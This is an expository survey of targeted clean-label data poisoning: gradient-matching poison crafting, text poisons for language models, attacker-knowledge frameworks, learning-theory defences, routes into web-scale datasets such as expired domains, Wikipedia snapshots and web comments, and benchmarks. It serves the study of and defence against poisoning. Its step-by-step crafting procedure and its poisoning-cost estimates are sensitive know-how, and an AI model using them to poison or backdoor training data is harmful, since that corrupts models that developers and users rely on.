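1. The attacker takes one network trained on clean data and fixes its parameters. The attacker then selects P training images from the poison class and gives them random changes within the perturbation bound.
2. The attacker shifts, crops and sometimes mirrors each poison at random, as a victim might during training, and computes B.
3. The attacker differentiates B with respect to the original pixels, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers B and trims any change that exceeds the bound.
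4. After 250 repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the attacker starts again with new random changes. Out of eight such runs, the attacker keeps the poisons with the lowest B.

Step 3 differentiates a gradient once and involves only the poisons, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. The attacker also doesn't need to know the entire training set.

### Augmentation, restarts and ensembles

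The random shifts and crops in step 2 matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, the attack always succeeded when neither side used augmentation. When only the victim augmented its images, success dropped to 32.5%, presumably because the pixel changes no longer lined up. It rose to 91% when the attacker also crafted the poisons under random augmentation. Geiping and colleagues found that this improved robustness about as much as an ensemble of eight surrogates, without the extra computation.

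The optimisation can settle on a mediocre set of pixel changes, and restarting it from a new random point may lead to a better one. The attacker can compare the results by their value of B without training a victim model. Longer optimisation also helps. With 50 repetitions instead of 250, the success rate was only 40%.

An ensemble of surrogates helps most when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. In the CIFAR-10 part of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the variety of the surrogates mattered more than their number for transfer to other architectures. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of attempts against new ResNet-18 victims but in only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates raised the rate on ResNet-18 to 55%, but the rate on VGG11 was still only 7%. With two surrogates of each of three architectures, including VGG11, the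 same poisons succeeded in 49% of attempts against ResNet-18 and 35% against VGG11.

### When does alignment lower the adversarial loss?

The victim follows the gradient of its own training loss L and knows nothing of the adversarial loss A. Geiping and colleagues adapted a classical result on gradient descent to show when the victim's steps reduce A anyway. Let γ now stand for the angle between ∇A and ∇L at the current parameters, and let S be a constant that limits how quickly ∇A can change as the parameters move. A training step with learning rate η then changes A by at most

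−η ‖∇A‖ ‖∇L‖ cos γ + η² S ‖∇L‖².

The first part is the reduction that the attacker gets from the alignment. The second allows for the curvature of A, which can undo the reduction if the step is too long. Dividing by η‖∇L‖² shows that A falls whenever

ηS < β cos γ · ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇L‖

for some fixed β below 1. (The proposition as printed has the ratio of the two gradients upside down, but the proof has it the right way round.) The gradients therefore have to point at least partly the same way, and the steps must be short enough. If A also has a lower limit and cos γ stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, ∇A shrinks to zero. The victim has then unknowingly trained its network to a stationary point of the attacker's objective.

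This explains how the attack can work but does not guarantee success. A stationary point can still have a high adversarial loss. More importantly, the proposition assumes that the alignment persists throughout training, while the attacker optimises it for a single set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues support this assumption by measuring the average cosine between the two gradients during the training of a ResNet-18. With poisoned data, the cosine stayed positive throughout. In clean training it started positive but became negative, which means that ordinary training was moving the network away from the wrong label.

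The perturbation bound limits how well the gradient alignment carries over from the parameters used for crafting to other parameters. Without a bound, the best poison would be a copy of the otter labelled "dog", because its gradient would match the target gradient at every θ. A tighter bound keeps the poison further from this copy.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10 poisoned 1% of the training set with a bound of 16 and trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch with augmentation. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with a single surrogate, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison with 24 surrogates. The gap is large even given the small sample of ten targets with eight victims each, but it may somewhat overstate MetaPoison's weakness, because MetaPoison's settings had been tuned for a bound of 8 combined with colour shifts. Gradient matching's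 own success rate also depends heavily on the conditions, and was 45% on the benchmark, which used a bound of 8 and 100 fixed attack scenarios.

The saving in computation made it possible to attack ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. The attacker could download a pretrained network and craft the poisons in less than four GPU-hours, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days. They report that the attack compromised a ResNet-34 when 0.1% of the images were altered by less than 8 per pixel value, but they give no success rate for this example. For the smaller ResNet-18, they report an 80% success rate when altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 per pixel value. They usually tested ten targets and trained one ImageNet victim for each, so this is about eight successes in ten attempts.

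The ImageNet attack alters a smaller share of the dataset than the CIFAR-10 attack, but a much larger share of the one class that all the poisons come from. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.1% of the training set is about as many images as an average class contains. In the otter example, the attacker therefore has to alter practically every labrador in the dataset, or about half of them with a budget of 0.05%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a budget of 1% covers a tenth of the poison class.

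### From one photograph to many views

An attacker rarely knows the exact photograph that the victim's network will classify. It may show a car from a different angle than the attacker's picture, for example. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by replacing the target's features with the average over several pictures of the same object. With five views of a car and only the last layer trainable, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on about 50% of the views that the attacker had not used. This was 16 percentage points more than with a single view, with five poisons in both cases.

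Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, studied the same problem for victims that train from scratch. They suspected that gradient matching generalised poorly because the cosine ignores the length of the gradients. The obvious alternative is to minimise the squared distance ‖gₚ − gₜ‖², which depends on both length and direction. Geiping and colleagues had already tried this for single known targets. The distance worked better on very narrow networks, but on a standard ResNet-18 it lowered the success rate from 91% to 61%. Chen and colleagues multiplied the two measures:

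D = ‖gₚ − gₜ‖² · (1 − cos(gₚ, gₜ)).

In their measurements, minimising D aligned the directions about as well as using the cosine alone, and it reduced the distance too. They also retrained the surrogate on the current poisons four times during crafting, so that it would reflect the poisons' effect so far.

The table gives the attack success rates that Chen and colleagues measured for three ways of comparing gradients. The victim models trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16. The targets were unseen views of a particular car or unseen birds of a particular species.

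| Victim and target | Cosine | Squared distance | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cars | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 60% | 66% | 71% |
| Small convolutional network, cars | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| Small convolutional network, birds | 14% | 48% | 51% |

Across the four architectures tested, the product beat the cosine by an average of 21 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the distance, since the product beat the distance alone by fewer than 5 points on average. Birds were harder than cars, which fits the fact that two birds of a species differ more than two views of one car.

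The same formula also helped with single known targets, raising the average success rate over three architectures on the CIFAR-10 benchmark from 30% to 38% with one surrogate. The distance alone reached only 19%. Retraining the surrogate, which had helped with unseen views, reduced the average to 24%.

Chen and colleagues also found that augmenting images while crafting poisons can make the attack less successful. Against a ResNet-18 victim trained without augmentation, poisons crafted with augmentation succeeded in 34% of attempts, and poisons crafted without it succeeded in 79%. The attacker therefore does best by matching the victim's use of augmentation.

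### Poisons made of text

All these attacks make small changes to pixels. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because a language model reads it as a sequence of *tokens*, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) solves this by replacing each token of a poison with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary during crafting. The model then receives the average of the tokens' internal representations, weighted by these probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the attacker can adjust them by gradient descent, using a standard method called the Gumbel-Softmax trick. At the end, the attacker draws actual tokens from the optimised probabilities.

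The objective is again the cosine between two gradients. One is the gradient from training the model on a secret prompt followed by a secret response, and the other is the gradient from the poison. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method for dataset owners who want to find out whether someone has trained a model on their texts. The owner publishes the data with poisons mixed in, later enters the secret prompt into a suspect model, and checks whether the model ranks the tokens of the secret response among the most likely.

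Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisons making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among a model's top 20. For four secrets with one-token responses, the chance that all four responses would be in the top 20 is about 3 in 100 trillion. For the largest model and four five-token responses, they report a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ that a model trained without the poisons would match the responses as well as the poisoned model did. The poisons did not noticeably change performance on ordinary language benchmarks.

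Such figures show that the poisons affected the model, but they are not comparable to the success rates for images. A response token counts as a match if it is among the top candidates, even if the model would output something else. The task is also easier in one respect. The secret prompt is a random string of tokens, so the model doesn't learn a different continuation from clean training text, whereas an image classifier learns what an otter looks like from thousands of clean pictures.

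The poisons were gibberish. An off-the-shelf text-quality classifier marked all of them as low quality, so a developer who filters training data could remove them. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The exact model size mattered less in tests across sizes, where poisons crafted on the 1.4-billion-parameter model left a clearer trace in a 135-million-parameter model than poisons crafted on a model of that smaller size.

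## What must the attacker know, control and guess?

An attacker who crafts poisons has to predict how the victim will train the network. The attacker usually crafts the poisons once and puts them where the victim may collect them. The victim then collects and labels the data, trains the network and, perhaps months later, runs it on the target sample. Someone who makes adversarial examples against an online service can submit an image, look at the result and try again, but a poisoner normally gets no feedback until the network classifies the target sample, when it is too late to change the poisons. Before then, the attacker can test the poisons only on a surrogate model, and has to guess whatever those tests can't show.

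### The assumptions behind each attack

How much the attacker must know about the victim's network depends on the method. An attacker who controls the labels can add the otter photograph as a "dog" without knowing anything about the network. The influence-function attack and the original feature collision need the most knowledge, because they compute the poisons from the exact feature layers that the victim has frozen. This is realistic if the victim fine-tunes a public model, since the attacker can download the same weights. The convex polytope attack and Bullseye Polytope use a collection of surrogate networks instead. When the victim trains from scratch, there are no weights to know in advance, and MetaPoison and gradient matching need only surrogates that resemble the future network. Gradient matching succeeds much less often, however, if the architecture is different.

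Methods that solve the inner problem accurately, such as those of Biggio and colleagues and of Koh and Liang, depend most on knowledge of the training data. MetaPoison needs at least some data like the victim's. Gradient matching does too, unless the attacker can download a surrogate model already trained on similar data.

All these attacks require the attacker to place samples in the training set, and most experiments assume the attacker can. In federated learning, the attacker instead needs access to a client's device or its data.

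Clean-label attacks also depend on the victim labelling the poisons as the attacker expects. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested this for Android apps in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* They added features of malicious apps, such as requests for certain permissions, to benign apps and submitted 19,632 of the results to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They report that 89% kept their benign label, but this excludes 7,785 apps whose originals the scanners had since come to regard as malicious. Including those apps lowers the figure to 54%. An attacker who starts from apps that the scanners currently accept can expect the higher rate, at which about one poison in nine still gets the wrong label.

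The attacker must also know the target sample in advance, and the network must later receive it unchanged. A malware author who wants a detector to pass a particular app can ensure both, because they own it. Someone who wants an otter misclassified can often ensure neither, and may have to craft poisons for several views of it, as Aghakhani and colleagues did for cars.

Between collection and training, the victim may crop, resize, rewrite or discard samples. Gradient matching becomes much less reliable if the victim crops images at random and the attacker has not prepared for it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that automatically rewriting training documents removed the effect of unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the poisons that made a claim in ordinary language. The gibberish poisons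 of Bouaziz and colleagues would presumably not survive rewriting.

A poison's effect can fade if the victim continues training the model on clean data. Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then trained them on clean examples of instructions and answers. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

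### What partial knowledge costs the attacker

Published attacks usually make several of these assumptions at once, which makes it hard to see how much each one matters. Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL framework to vary them separately. The name stands for four things an attacker may have more or less of:

- *Features*: which properties of a sample the attacker can see.
- *Algorithm*: what the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
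- *Instances*: which of the victim's training samples the attacker has.
- *Leverage*: which features the attacker can change.

They tested the framework with their own clean-label attack, StingRay. The attacker takes samples of the poison class that are already close to the target and makes them slightly more similar to it. One victim was Drebin, an Android malware detector with a linear classifier and about 545,000 yes-or-no features. The target was a malicious app, and the attacker copied ten of its features into each of up to 425 benign apps, about 0.5% of the training set. The other victim was a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rates on the victim's model.

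| What the attacker lacks | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| Features | 3% (sees 20% of the features) | 63% (sees only the centre of each image) |
| Algorithm | 33% (uses another training method) | 65% (uses a network with one layer fewer) |
| Instances | 27% (has 10% of the training set) | 68% (has 70% of the training set) |
| Leverage | 32% (can change about 40% of the features) | 71% (can change half of each image) |

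Hiding features protected the malware detector best. Even an attacker who saw 60% of them succeeded only 12% of the time, because a surrogate trained on part of the features approximated the real detector poorly. Hiding features barely protected the image classifier. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the outer parts of an image are less specific to it, so an attacker who sees only the centre misses little.

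The same experiments show that an attacker without feedback from the victim can misjudge whether an attack will work. When the attacker saw 20% of the malware features, 79% of the attacks looked successful on the surrogate, but only 3% worked on the victim. Tests on the surrogate can also underestimate success. In one test, the attacker did not know the detector's regularisation, a setting that limits how closely it fits individual samples. Only 38% of the attacks looked successful on the surrogate, and the attacker released only those. As a result, 35% of all the attacks worked, but 48% would have worked if the attacker had released every set of poisons.

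Limited leverage was an even greater obstacle in attacks on two other systems. One predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the official vulnerability databases, and succeeded 6% of the time despite knowing everything about the model. The other system predicts data breaches at companies. StingRay succeeded against it 63% of the time in one scenario, but 5% of the time in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

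The rates for images probably overstate how well the attack works. The poison class was always the one the network ranked second for the target sample, so the attacker needed only the smallest change in the prediction. The victim also updated an already trained network instead of training one from scratch, and Suciu and colleagues chose the share of poisons per batch that worked best.

### Random choices during training

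Even when the attacker had full knowledge, the image attack appeared to succeed on the attacker's own copy in 78% of cases but worked on the victim in only 70%. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to the software, which did not always process the samples in exactly the same order. The attacker must also guess such random choices. Several theoretical papers examine whether deliberate randomness can protect a learner.

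Their setting is a game with two possible labels. The n training samples and one target sample are drawn at random from the same source. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's correct label, and may replace a share η of the training samples with arbitrary samples and labels. The learner trains on the resulting set and then labels the target. The attacker can tailor the poisoned set to each target, and the learner must still label most targets correctly. Because this attacker knows the complete training set and has unlimited computing power, a guarantee against it also holds against weaker, more realistic attackers.

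Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied problems in which at least one of the rules available to the learner is always right. Their first attacker can't see the learner's random choices. If b of the n samples may be poisoned, the learner picks √(n/b) samples at random and ignores the rest. The chance that this selection contains any poison is at most √(b/n). With a million samples and 100 poisons, the learner trains on 100 samples and has at least a 99% chance of avoiding every poison. If the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, the selection grows and the risk falls. Anything learnable without the attack therefore remains learnable with it, but the learner has to throw away almost all its data.

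An attacker who knew the selection in advance could poison those 100 samples. Against this stronger attacker, Gao and colleagues use a different learner, which divides the training set into groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned sample then affects only a small part of the vote. This result also requires the poisoned share to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share η, *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best achievable error is proportional to ηd. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the learner's rules are by the largest number of points they can label in every possible combination.

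Most real problems have no perfect rule; theorists call this the *agnostic* case. The simplest example is predicting a coin toss. The learner sees a record of 10,000 tosses and predicts that the next will be whichever side came up more often. If the coin is fair, the learner is wrong half the time without an attack. The number of heads in the record is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter 1% of the record can nearly always make the wrong side the majority, and the learner is then wrong about 98% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every learner that makes no random choices has a weakness of this kind.

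*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can remove much of the weakness by making random choices. The learner can predict heads with a probability that rises gradually with the number of heads in the record, instead of switching abruptly at 5,000. Altering 1% of the tosses then changes this probability only a little. In general, the lowest achievable excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best available rule without an attack, is about √(dη), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For the coin, d is 1, so a budget η of 1% adds roughly ten percentage points to the learner's error.

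The coin example also shows why no learner can do much better. To perform well on clean data, a learner must mostly predict tails when the coin's chance of heads is √η below one half, and mostly heads when it is √η above. The attacker can shift the apparent chance of heads by about η. It takes about 1/√η such shifts to get from the first coin to the second, so at least one of them must change the learner's probability of predicting heads by about √η. The attacker chooses a coin for which the shift has this effect.

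The learner's random choices do not have to stay secret. Suppose the learner draws a number u between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if its probability for heads is greater than u. An attacker who sees u can change the prediction only if the permitted alterations can push that probability past u. But the attacker had to choose the coin before the learner drew u, and u seldom falls in the narrow range through which the alterations can move the probability. Chornomaz and colleagues prove in general that for every learner with a guarantee against attackers who can't see its random choices, another has the same guarantee against attackers who can.

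These bounds offer little reassurance about neural networks. With a budget of 0.1%, √(dη) reaches 1 at a VC dimension of 1,000, and an excess error of 1 guarantees nothing. Large networks have much higher VC dimensions. The proofs also concern learners that use randomness in a particular way, whereas ordinary training only starts from random parameters and shuffles the samples. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that randomly switching off some inputs during training did not protect models against targeted poisoning.

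### Can an attacker place samples in real training sets?

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker has access to the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get that access. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired, so whoever buys the domain decides what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. They also registered a few such domains and logged the requests. Across the ten datasets they studied, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

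With this kind of access, the attacker can act even after the dataset is published, as long as the victim has not downloaded it yet. The attacker still cannot change the captions. To test whether that matters, Carlini and colleagues took their own copy of LAION-400M, replaced 1,000 images whose existing captions suited the attack, and trained a model that matches images with text. With 0.00025% of the dataset poisoned, the model gave the target image the intended wrong label in 60% of cases.

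People rarely inspect individual images in a collection of this size. An attacker who can put any picture under a caption that mentions a dog therefore has much less need to keep perturbations within a bound of 8 or to keep images of labradors recognizable. Crafted clean-label poisons are more useful where people or antivirus programs check the samples, as in the Android example.

An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers train on through periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any malicious edit that is present when the software copies the page. From past edits and the regular timing of the snapshots, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. They made no edits, and expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker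 well below this figure.

They also searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owner and then served different images, and found no sign of an attack. They informed the maintainers, who then began to publish cryptographic hashes for six datasets. These digital fingerprints reveal any change to an image. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to the most widely used download program. However, checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or letting moderators correct a snapshot before its release. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability.

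Newer evidence covers general web pages, which make up most of the training text for language models. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left by an attacker on a web page would end up in such a dataset. Without posting anything, they replaced comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through public filtering software. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates give about 0.13% of all pages. Advertisements did not work as a route into the data because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

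Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of its size. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Their 0.13% estimate may be too high, because it counts every page with a detected comment section as open to the attacker, although registration requirements, spam filters and moderators would block some comments. The attacker also can't choose which pages the dataset will include. That matters little for a backdoor that can use any 250 documents, but much more for the ImageNet attack, in which the attacker had to alter about half the pictures of one particular class.

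## How reliably do crafted samples work?

By 2020, researchers had published several attacks that usually gave a chosen image the label the attacker wanted, but each group had picked its own networks, training settings and limits. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four of these experiments in a common framework and then varied the conditions. Two of the attacks were backdoors, and the other two were feature collision and the convex polytope attack, which target a single unaltered sample.

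The original experiments ran only 30 trials per setting for feature collision and 50 for the convex polytope attack. They reused the same pretrained networks and mostly the same pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting and drew the network, the target and the poison class at random for each trial. Even with 100 trials, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

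In setups close to the originals, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and the convex polytope attack in 88%. Both attacks succeeded less often on the class pairs used in the original papers. Feature collision got airplanes classified as frogs in 80% of trials, and the convex polytope attack got frogs classified as ships in 83%. Shafahi and colleagues had measured only 53% for airplanes and frogs, 27 points below the replication's result, even though the replication tried to stay close to the original setup.

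### One change at a time

The table shows what happened to the two attacks when Schwarzschild and colleagues altered the setup.

| Change to the setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Normalised and augmented images, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Normalised and augmented images, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (no change) |
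| ResNet-18 features pretrained on another dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target photograph mirrored after crafting | 7% | 40% |

Feature collision lost nearly all its effectiveness under a perturbation bound of 8. The original version has no hard limit on pixel changes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat image that it altered beyond recognition. The attack's success also depended on a small, outdated network. The convex polytope attack still worked under the tighter bound, although its original bound was 25.5, which leaves visible noise.

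SGD is the mini-batch gradient descent described at the beginning, here with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adam also adapts the step size for each parameter. The two original papers used only Adam, while most people who train image networks use SGD. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that SGD makes networks significantly harder to poison, but their results support this for only one of the two attacks. When SGD replaced Adam, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 37% to 12% (the main text of the paper gives 19%), while that of feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that could be chance. Most of the reduction in feature collision's success came from normalisation, which rescales the pixel values, and augmentation. Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced these together, so their separate effects are unknown.

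They also suggest that proper transfer learning, in which the pretraining data and the new data don't overlap, may be less vulnerable. The 16% for feature collision is weak evidence for this, because the same test also replaced the original network with ResNet-18, on which the attack's success rate was already only 4%. The convex polytope attack, which had already used ResNet-18, did better with features from another dataset.

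Another experiment varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison budget at 1%. With 5 poisons among 500 images, the convex polytope attack always succeeded and feature collision succeeded 46% of the time. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, the convex polytope attack succeeded only 26% of the time and feature collision 78%. A budget given only as a percentage therefore doesn't determine how strong an attack is. The convex polytope attack may have done so well on the small set because a last layer trained on few images can usually fit every poison, as it did in the dog-versus-fish task.

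### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set standard conditions for future work. Every attack receives the same 100 randomly drawn combinations of target and base images, and no pixel may change by more than 8. In the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning tests, the victim freezes features learned on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and trains a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker either has the victim's feature layers or must attack two other architectures without seeing them. In the tests of training from scratch, the victim trains a network for 200 epochs with SGD and augmentation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. The attacker crafts the poisons on a ResNet-18, and the result is an average over victims with three architectures. Similar tests on TinyImageNet use 250 poisons.

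| Attack | CIFAR-10, known features | CIFAR-10, unknown features | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known features | TinyImageNet, unknown features | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

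Bullseye Polytope still succeeded when the attacker knew the features, and gradient matching was the only attack that worked on networks trained from scratch on both datasets. Neither backdoor attack exceeded a 10% success rate. The lowest rates in the table are close to what would be expected without an attack. A clean ResNet-18 in these experiments misclassified about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If its errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, it would assign a random target image to a randomly chosen poison class about 0.6% of the time.

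Some of the table's figures are also uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 16% and 24% instead of 22% and 33% for the two older attacks with known features on CIFAR-10. The from-scratch tests on TinyImageNet had only 25 trials, so Bullseye Polytope's 12-point lead over gradient matching is a difference of three successful trials.

An old attack can work well with a larger budget. With 250 poisons among the 2,500 transfer-learning images, feature collision succeeded in 93% of attempts with known features, compared with 49% for the convex polytope attack. When the attacker crafted the 250 poisons on several architectures, feature collision succeeded in 69% of attempts against unknown features. But 250 images is the size of an entire class in this test. To see how much of a class one attacker might supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10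 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The most frequent source for each class supplied 14 of the dog pictures and 5 to 9 of the pictures in every other class.

In from-scratch tests on CIFAR-10, the best average success rate has risen from about 2% for the feature-space attacks to 46% for newer attacks. Geiping and colleagues measured an average of 30% for gradient matching with one surrogate, slightly above the 26% in the table. The whole difference came from one architecture, MobileNetV2, where they measured 36% and Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 25%. With six surrogates of three architectures, the average rose to 41%. Chen and colleagues, who match the length of the gradients as well as their direction, reached 46% with four ResNet-18 surrogates. Their attack succeeded in 61% of trials on ResNet-18 and 57% on MobileNetV2, but only 19% on VGG11.

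Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, the commercial service that Huang and colleagues had attacked with MetaPoison. They uploaded a copy of ImageNet in which they had poisoned 0.1% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 32, and trained five models with the same target. The poison class was among the five most likely labels every time but came first only once, so by the strict definition the attack succeeded in one of five trials.

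### Easy and hard targets

All these rates are averages over many targets. Xu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 airplanes with a budget of 1% and tested each one in eight trials. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but all eight trials succeeded in 58.67% of the cases, and at most three succeeded in 17.44%. Success against one particular photograph may therefore be close to certain or quite unlikely, depending on the photograph and the poison class.

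Xu and colleagues propose four measures that predict the difficulty without running an attack. The first is *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). Someone trains R networks on clean data for E epochs each and records after every epoch whether the network classifies the target sample xₜ correctly:

EPA(xₜ) = (1/RE) Σᵣ Σₑ 1[network r classifies xₜ correctly after epoch e].

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If ten networks each train for 100 epochs and give the correct label after 950 of the 1,000 epochs, the EPA is 0.95.

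The *dominant prediction score* (DPS) replaces the correct label with the label the networks output most often, so it also works for unlabeled images. Among the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, that label was correct 99.55% of the time.

The other two measures take the poison class into account. The *poisoning distance* is the smallest learning rate s at which a single training step on the mislabelled target would make the network output the poison class. This step changes the parameters from θ to θ − s·gₜ(θ), where gₜ(θ) is the gradient of the mislabelled target that gradient matching imitates. A binary search finds the distance in a fraction of a second. The fourth measure is a *lower bound on the poison budget*. Training can settle at the altered parameters only if the poisons' gradients cancel those of the clean samples there, and the bound estimates the smallest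 share of poisons that could do this.

A sample that clean networks classify consistently is harder to poison because the gradients of many clean training samples push its score towards the correct class in every run and at almost every stage of training. The poisons have to outweigh this push for long enough that the target is misclassified when training stops. For a sample whose label keeps changing, the clean data push in conflicting directions, so a slight additional push from the poisons can decide the outcome. Shafahi and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2018, when feature collision had a 17% higher success rate on targets chosen to be far from the other samples of their class than on random targets.

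The network's confidence at the end of training doesn't show which targets are easier to poison. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images that the attacker wanted classified as birds. The first group had an average EPA of 0.996 and an average final confidence in "airplane" of 99.85%, and the attack succeeded 47% of the time. The second group's predictions had been less steady during training, with an average EPA of 0.925. Its average final confidence was slightly higher, at 99.99%, yet the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

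For the main test, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class, attacked each image with all nine possible poison classes and trained eight networks per attack, 72,000 in total. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on low-EPA images and 47.28% on high-EPA images. For cats and dogs, the classes on which clean networks make the most errors, even high-EPA images were easy to poison. Attacks on cats succeeded 92% of the time even with the least favourable poison class. In a separate test on ten high-EPA and ten low-EPA dogs, the success rates were 96% and 99% respectively at a budget of 1%. The gap widened at smaller budgets, with rates of 74% and 96% at 0.5%, and 26% and 66% at 0.1%.

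Some of the success on easy targets may not be due to poisoning. One of the low-EPA cars had an EPA of 0.03, so clean networks almost always misclassified it. Before comparing poison classes, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and poison class because a clean network already output the poison class. The 93.83% may include some such pairs. The transfer-learning experiments avoid most of this problem because they required every target to be classified correctly at the end of all clean training runs. In those experiments, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded on 95% of the low-EPA targets and 50% of the high-EPA ones.

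EPA separates extreme targets better than it ranks ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for gradient matching, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where the relationship was sometimes reversed. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the high-EPA targets and 25% of the low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that, with 500 images per class, the networks learned too little for their predictions during training to be informative.

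The poisoning distance and the budget bound are also sometimes wrong. Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest poison class for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The distance put the two in the wrong order for cats and horses, and the bound did so for dogs and horses.

### Which targets should a test use?

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because an average over random ones overstates what an attack can do in the worst case. Hard targets also help researchers compare attacks. If two attacks both succeed on nearly every cat image, researchers need more difficult images to tell which is stronger. Adding poisons doesn't ensure success on these targets. In one test, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased gradient matching's success rate on hard (high-EPA) targets from 64% to 73%.

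"Worst case" here means the worst case for the attacker, but someone protecting a system usually needs the worst case for the defender. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe. If any suitcase will do, the attacker can train a few clean surrogates, compute the EPA of several candidates and pick one that the networks classify inconsistently. The success rate for easy targets is then the relevant one. Testing only hard targets would make the system look safer than it is and credit a defence with stopping attacks that were likely to fail anyway.

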